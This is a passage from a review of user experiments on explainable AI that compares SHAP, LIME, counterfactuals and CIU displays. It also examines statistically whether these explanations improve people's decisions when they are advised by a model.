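The experiment by Spillner and colleagues supports this for some displays. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer, the odds of switching to the AI's answer were 4.9 times as high with a bar chart as with no explanation, and 6.5 times as high with text. Participants with no previous experience of AI who read text explanations switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%).

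Some of the difference could be due to a change of AI, though. The groups with no explanation or with highlighted data took part in a first round, with suggestions that the researchers had scripted. The bar charts and text were tested in a second round, which used a real model and explanations from SHAP.

In other experiments, explanations haven't consistently made people more likely to follow the AI. Alufaisan and colleagues found that anchors made no significant difference to how often people did so, and Kuhl and Bush found the same for counterfactuals. In the loan experiment, people overrode 43% of all recommendations without an explanation, 40% with LIME and 39% with SHAP. In Bauer and colleagues' experiment, investors overrode more predictions with LIME (27.8%) than without it (22.6%), a difference large enough to remain after some allowance for repeated decisions by the same people.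 The paper also describes people with explanations as more likely to "rubberstamp" a prediction, which contradicts its own figures.

General persuasion is therefore a risk with particular displays and users, and a poor explanation of why the average benefit is so small.

### Do people already know what the explanation shows?

An explanation can be accurate and easy to read but useless if it points to something obvious. *Explanations are a Means to an End* provides the most direct evidence for this in its reanalysis of the text sentiment experiment. Even the best possible combination of people's own answers and the explanations would hardly have done better than the answers alone.

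In the experiments by Weerts and colleagues, SHAP may mostly have confirmed what people already thought. Before the second experiment, the researchers asked 20 students how each fact about a pupil should affect the prediction, and for most pupils SHAP's values agreed strongly with the students' intuitions. In the capsule-endoscopy experiment, too, most highlights could only confirm what people had already seen.

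This reason fits the evidence better than inattention or persuasion does, but it isn't complete. SHAP also drew people's attention to facts they would otherwise have left out, and their accuracy hardly changed. An explanation can tell people something new about the model without telling them anything new about the case. For example, a model might predict that a married graduate who works long hours earns more than $50,000. SHAP may give high values to marriage, education and hours whether or not this person earns that much. The reader learns why the model expects a high income, but not whether this person is an exception.

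To catch the error, the reader has to have information that the model lacks or recognise that the model's prediction rests on a bad reason. A doctor might catch it when the explanation highlights a bubble instead of a lesion. Students who guess a stranger's income from the same five facts as the model have much less basis for spotting an error. In their written reflections on the first experiment, the students reported relying mainly on those facts and the model's confidence.

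People might also need time to learn a model's typical mistakes, and most experiments give them little chance. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) identified only ten studies that gave participants feedback on their performance during the main task. But feedback alone may not be enough, because participants in the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues received it after each of 50 decisions and still gained nothing measurable from the anchors.

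## Experiments that compare feature attribution with counterfactuals

Counterfactuals, which describe a changed case that would get a different result, are the main alternative to the feature attributions that LIME and SHAP produce. Supporters argue that counterfactuals suit the way people ask for reasons. Haag's meta-analysis found no significant difference between types of explanation, but it pooled many tasks. Experiments that test several types on the same task compare them more directly.

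### Why this rather than that

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews research from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other. One of its main conclusions is that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, most often something they had expected. Miller calls the actual event the fact and the alternative the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "Because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that too.

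Contrastive answers can also be shorter. An explanation of why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider" only needs to mention that the animal has six legs. A complete explanation would have to cover its eyes, wings and everything else that makes it a beetle.

Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who argue that not all explanations are contrastive, because people also ask plain questions out of curiosity, with no foil in mind.

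Miller's argument, if right, supports contrastive explanations in general, and counterfactuals are only one kind. For the refused loan applicant, approval is the foil, and a repayment record of 0.286 instead of 0.1 is a counterfactual. A feature attribution can also explain why the applicant was refused rather than approved. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) tested attributions that showed why GPT-2, an early language model, had chosen one word rather than a named alternative. People predicted the model's output better with these than with ordinary attributions, and found them useful more often.

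Someone also has to work out which foil, or alternative outcome, a person has in mind. A loan decision has only one alternative, but a predicted house price has thousands. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) proposes predicting the answer a person would probably have given and using that as the foil.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) cites a study of autonomous vehicles in which people understood contrastive explanations no better than ordinary "why" explanations, but were better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss when given contrastive ones.

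### Predicting who is over the limit

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested whether counterfactuals help people learn how a system works. Their 127 online participants used an imaginary app that judged whether people had drunk too much to drive. It based its answer on units of alcohol, weight, drinking time, gender and whether the person had eaten.

Participants predicted the app's answer for 40 people and saw the correct answer after each one. One group also saw a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another saw a causal explanation, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". The control group saw only "John is over the limit". Everyone then predicted the app's answers for 40 new people without feedback or explanations.

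| Outcome | Counterfactual | Causal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, both phases | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction, 8 to 40 | 27.83 | 22.79 | 25.86 |
| Trust, 8 to 40 | 26.15 | 20.21 | 23.12 |

The counterfactual group made about four more correct predictions out of 80 than the control group (p = 0.003). The causal group did not differ significantly from either. People were more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations (p = 0.002), but not significantly more than with no explanation.

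Some of the gain in accuracy may come from guessing rather than better understanding. Participants could answer "don't know", so a group that guessed more often would have got more predictions right. Warren and colleagues also describe the assignment to groups as random in one place and "in fixed order" in another.

The causal explanations are only a rough stand-in for LIME or SHAP, because they named one feature and gave no measure of its effect. They also gave less information than the counterfactuals, since "4 units" is a single value above the limit, while "3 units instead of 4" gives a value on each side of it. The counterfactuals may have helped because of this extra information, regardless of their grammatical form.

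Between the practice and test phases, all groups improved on questions about gender and eating, which have two possible values, but not on questions about weight, time or units. This matters for explanations of loans and prices, where most features are numbers.

Later evidence is more favourable to counterfactuals. According to Choudhury and colleagues, Warren's team ran two further experiments with more than 330 people. They report that counterfactuals led to better predictions than causal explanations did.

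*For Better or Worse* (2023) compared upward counterfactuals, which describe how a result could have been better, with downward ones, which describe how it could have been worse. Only the upward ones clearly improved performance compared with no explanation. Yet the upward group and the control group rated the information about equally usable (0.756 and 0.760 on a scale up to 1).

### Estimating who will reoffend

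Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, compared SHAP directly with DiCE, a program that generates several counterfactuals for one case. Each of 559 online participants read profiles of 30 real defendants and rated from 0 to 10 how likely each was to commit another crime before trial. A model trained on similar defendants gave its own risk score on the same scale. There were six groups:

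- Unaided participants saw only the profile.
- The score-only group also saw the model's score.
- The full SHAP group saw the score and every feature that had raised or lowered it, in order of importance.
- The short SHAP group saw the score and only the top feature in each direction.
- The diverse DiCE group saw the score and three counterfactuals that could change any of the model's six features.
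- The selective DiCE group saw the score and three counterfactuals that could change only age, previous convictions and the degree of the charge.

The researchers scored each prediction as 1 − (f − o)², where f is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the defendant reoffended and 0 if not. A rating of 7 out of 10 therefore scores 0.91 if the defendant reoffends and 0.51 otherwise. They then calculated each group's gain:

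gain = (group's score − unaided score) / (model's score − unaided score)

A gain of 0 means the group did no better than unaided people, and a gain of 1 means it matched the model's score of 0.80.

| Group | Prediction score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Full SHAP | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Short SHAP | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Diverse DiCE | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Selective DiCE | 0.74 | 0.38 |

All four groups with explanations did significantly better than the unaided group, but none did significantly better than the group with only the score. Gains were larger with SHAP than with DiCE, though Ibrahim and colleagues report no test of that difference.

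These gains are less impressive than they look. The published figures imply that unaided people scored about 0.71. Someone who answered 5 every time, without reading the profiles, would score 0.75, a gain of about 0.45. The model's score may have helped mainly by making people's answers less extreme.

Ibrahim and colleagues also measured how far the model moved each prediction:

influence = (person's prediction − average unaided prediction) / (model's prediction − average unaided prediction)

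If unaided people put a defendant's risk at 0.4 on average, the model predicts 0.8 and a participant answers 0.6, the influence is 0.5. An influence of 0 means the participant ignored the model, and 1 means they adopted its prediction. The researchers left out cases where the model's prediction and the unaided average were less than 0.05 apart, because dividing by such a small number gives unreliable results.

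In every group that saw the score, the model had more influence on people for whom it happened to be more accurate. That is sensible, but it didn't depend on explanations, because the score-only group showed the same pattern. No group adjusted the model's influence according to how fairly it treated black and white defendants.

The researchers conclude that the two types of explanation serve different goals. People's ratings of the model's accuracy matched its actual accuracy only in the diverse DiCE group, and their ratings of its fairness matched its actual fairness only in the full SHAP group. This is weak evidence, because about one of the 20 tests of this kind would be significant by chance, not counting the tests of whether people adjusted to accuracy, which every group passed. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another also doesn't show that the groups differ.

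When the model wrongly labelled a defendant high or low risk, people shown diverse DiCE counterfactuals made better predictions than people shown only the score (p < 0.05). No other explanation had this effect. But their overall gain was slightly lower than the score-only group's, so they probably did worse when the model was right. They may simply have followed the model less.

Neither SHAP nor DiCE improved all three of accuracy, fairness and reliability. No explanation significantly reduced the difference in participants' false alarms between black and white defendants, compared with showing the score alone.

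Participants had more specific complaints about the counterfactuals than about SHAP. One objected that the counterfactuals described what would have changed the algorithm's answer and "not why it decided the way it did". Others said the examples were too unlike the real defendant, with very different ages or far more convictions. DiCE had generated the examples at random, so a method that looked for smaller changes might have done better.

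The task was also a poor fit for counterfactuals. Participants had to estimate a probability, but the counterfactuals showed what would move the model's score across the line between 5 and 6. Participants who learned that a younger defendant would have crossed that line still couldn't tell from this whether the defendant in front of them deserved a 6 or a 9.

### Single counterfactuals and ranges

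Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested a newer kind of counterfactual that gives a range of values for each feature instead of a single value. For example, a single-value counterfactual might give 95 square metres as a living space at which a house would be worth less, while the newer kind might give 90 to 100 square metres.

The 236 online participants estimated the prices of Dutch houses described by ten features. Each person saw SHAP importance scores, single counterfactuals, counterfactual ranges or no explanation. In the first block of 20 houses, they saw the AI's prediction and any explanation before estimating the true price. In the second, they saw only the features and estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction. In the third, they chose for each of 30 houses whether to rely on the AI or make their own estimate.

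The table shows how each explanation changed the error in the first block, compared with no explanation. The units are standard deviations of the error, after it was transformed to make its distribution more regular.

| Explanation | Change in price error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP importance scores | −0.097 | 0.163 |
| Single counterfactuals | −0.123 | 0.079 |
| Counterfactual ranges | −0.164 | below 0.05 |

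Only ranges significantly reduced the error. According to the abstract, the results "clearly show the superiority" of ranges over the other explanations, but according to the discussion, the explanation types did not differ significantly from one another. Ranges beat single counterfactuals by only 0.041. Assuming groups of similar size, the published coefficients and p-values suggest that a direct test would give a p-value of about 0.56 for that difference and about 0.34 for ranges against SHAP.

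Even the advantage over no explanation is uncertain. The same calculation gives a p-value of about 0.02 for ranges, slightly above the 0.017 threshold that a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons with the control group would set.

Röber and colleagues assigned each person to one explanation type, so the comparison is between separate groups of about 59 people. The abstract nevertheless calls the design within-subjects (within-participant), possibly because everyone went through all three blocks.

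Participants could see the AI's prediction when they made these estimates, so the lower error shows better use of the prediction and explanation together. Röber and colleagues treat it as a sign that people understood the model better. In the second block, which tested understanding more directly, no group was significantly better at predicting the AI's output or the true price.

In the third block, people who had seen ranges chose the AI more often than the control group did (p < 0.01), while the SHAP and single-counterfactual groups did not. The coefficient of 3.989 means their odds of choosing the AI were about 54 times those of otherwise similar people in the control group. An odds ratio that large probably means many participants chose the AI almost every time or hardly ever. When the researchers hid three of the ten features, every group chose the AI more than half the time and the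 difference disappeared.

Choosing the AI was usually wise in this experiment, because people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. But the researchers didn't vary the AI's accuracy, so the results can't show whether people would have followed an inaccurate model just as readily.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to choose a foil for a numeric prediction. Every counterfactual described a house that the AI would value at €50,000 less, but a participant who thought the AI's price was too low would have wanted to know why it wasn't higher.

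### Ratings and decisions across eight conditions

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Silva, Schrum and colleagues tested seven types of explanation and a condition with no explanation. A virtual agent advised the 286 participants as they answered common-sense questions about imaginary people, and its advice was wrong on five of the 14 main questions. The counterfactuals named the second most likely answer and described how the story would have to change for that answer to be right, so they were contrastive in Miller's sense.

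Participants rated how explainable the agent was on 30 items, with a possible total of 30 to 210.

| Condition | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 177 |
| Similar cases | 172 |
| Most relevant feature, in a sentence | 170 |
| Feature importance, in a table | 167 |
| Percentage of experts choosing each answer | 166 |
| Decision tree | 164 |
| No explanation | 158 |
| Probability of each answer | 145 |

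Counterfactuals were the only type of explanation that people rated significantly higher than no explanation (p = 0.012). Their ten-point lead over feature importance was not significant, and some of it could be due to format, since the counterfactuals were written as sentences and the importance scores were shown in a table. People who saw no explanations still gave an average rating of 158, well above the scale's midpoint of 120, so the ratings partly reflect a general impression of the agent.

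The type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy, trust, completion time or how often people followed the agent. Silva and colleagues nevertheless conclude that explainability improves performance, because people who rated explainability higher also answered slightly more questions correctly. That correlation was only 0.15, and it doesn't show that explainability caused the better performance. People who found the questions easy may have found the explanations clear for the same reason.

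The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand and refined them in pilot studies. The experiment therefore tests well-written examples of each type, which may be clearer than what software such as SHAP or DiCE produces.

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found a similar pattern, although counterfactuals came closest of all the explanation types to improving accuracy. They still fell short of the researchers' threshold. In an analysis the researchers added afterwards, counterfactuals made people rely more on correct predictions with less mental effort. That would be a useful benefit if an experiment designed to test for it confirmed the result.

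### What this means for CIU

CIU also uses ranges, but they differ from the counterfactual ranges that Röber and colleagues tested. CIU's range shows which results a feature could produce, while a counterfactual range shows which feature values would produce a chosen result. For the refused loan applicant, CIU's range means that changing the repayment record could put the score anywhere from 0.3 to 1. A counterfactual range would mean that any repayment record from 0.286 to 1 leads to approval. The house-price experiment is therefore a reason to test CIU with approval ranges added, but it isn't evidence that CIU's existing displays work.

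CIU's potential influence plot comes closer to a counterfactual. Främling draws a pale bar for each feature's importance and covers part of it with a solid bar for its utility. The visible pale part shows how much a better value could improve the result, and the solid part shows how much a worse value could harm it. The applicant's savings would have a short, completely solid bar, and the repayment record would have a long bar that is nine tenths pale. If the finding about upward counterfactuals carries over, the pale part should help people most, and a simpler plot might show only the pale part.

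Främling's contrastive plot compares two cases, such as an expensive house and a cheaper one, to explain why one has a property that the other lacks. Miller's review distinguishes this question from why a single thing has one property rather than another. The experiments by Ibrahim, Röber, Warren, Silva and their colleagues all concern single cases, so they provide little evidence about Främling's plot.

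The capsule-endoscopy experiment did not test CIU's contrastive output, because its CIU group saw only yellow outlines. There appears to be no published user study in which people saw that output. *Cognitive Perspectives on Context-based Decisions and Explanations* (2021) argues from theory that CIU can answer questions such as "why did you not choose Y?". Anjomshoae and colleagues presented contrastive explanations of car choices and iris species but left usability testing for later. In 2024 Främling still listed user studies as future work. Counterfactuals in general have had much less user testing than attributions. Among the 79 user evaluations that Peixoto and colleagues reviewed, 33 covered SHAP, 30 LIME and nine counterfactuals.

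Främling attributes the lack of comparisons to other methods having no equivalent of CIU's special features. This means the outputs cannot be compared number by number, but researchers can still compare what people do with them. Röber and colleagues gave importance scores and counterfactual ranges to people with the same task, although the two have no common scale.

A test of CIU could do the same with loan decisions. One group would see only the model's decision. Four other groups would each see the decision with one type of explanation, either SHAP values, a counterfactual range, a potential influence plot or a contrastive comparison with an approved applicant. Participants would then predict the model's decisions on new applicants and choose which of two changes would be more likely to get a refused applicant approved. The changes would have to differ from any in the explanations, or the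 counterfactual group could copy the answer.

Such a test would need far more people than most experiments in this field have included. If the differences were as small as in the house-price experiment, and each person judged as many cases, the test would need roughly 500 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the advantage of ranges over SHAP, and about 1,350 per group for the same chance of detecting their advantage over single counterfactuals.

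The researchers would also have to check CIU's wording before showing it to anyone. In Främling's sample text for a Titanic passenger, a utility of 0.56 is labelled "higher than average", but a utility of 0.72 is labelled "lower than average".
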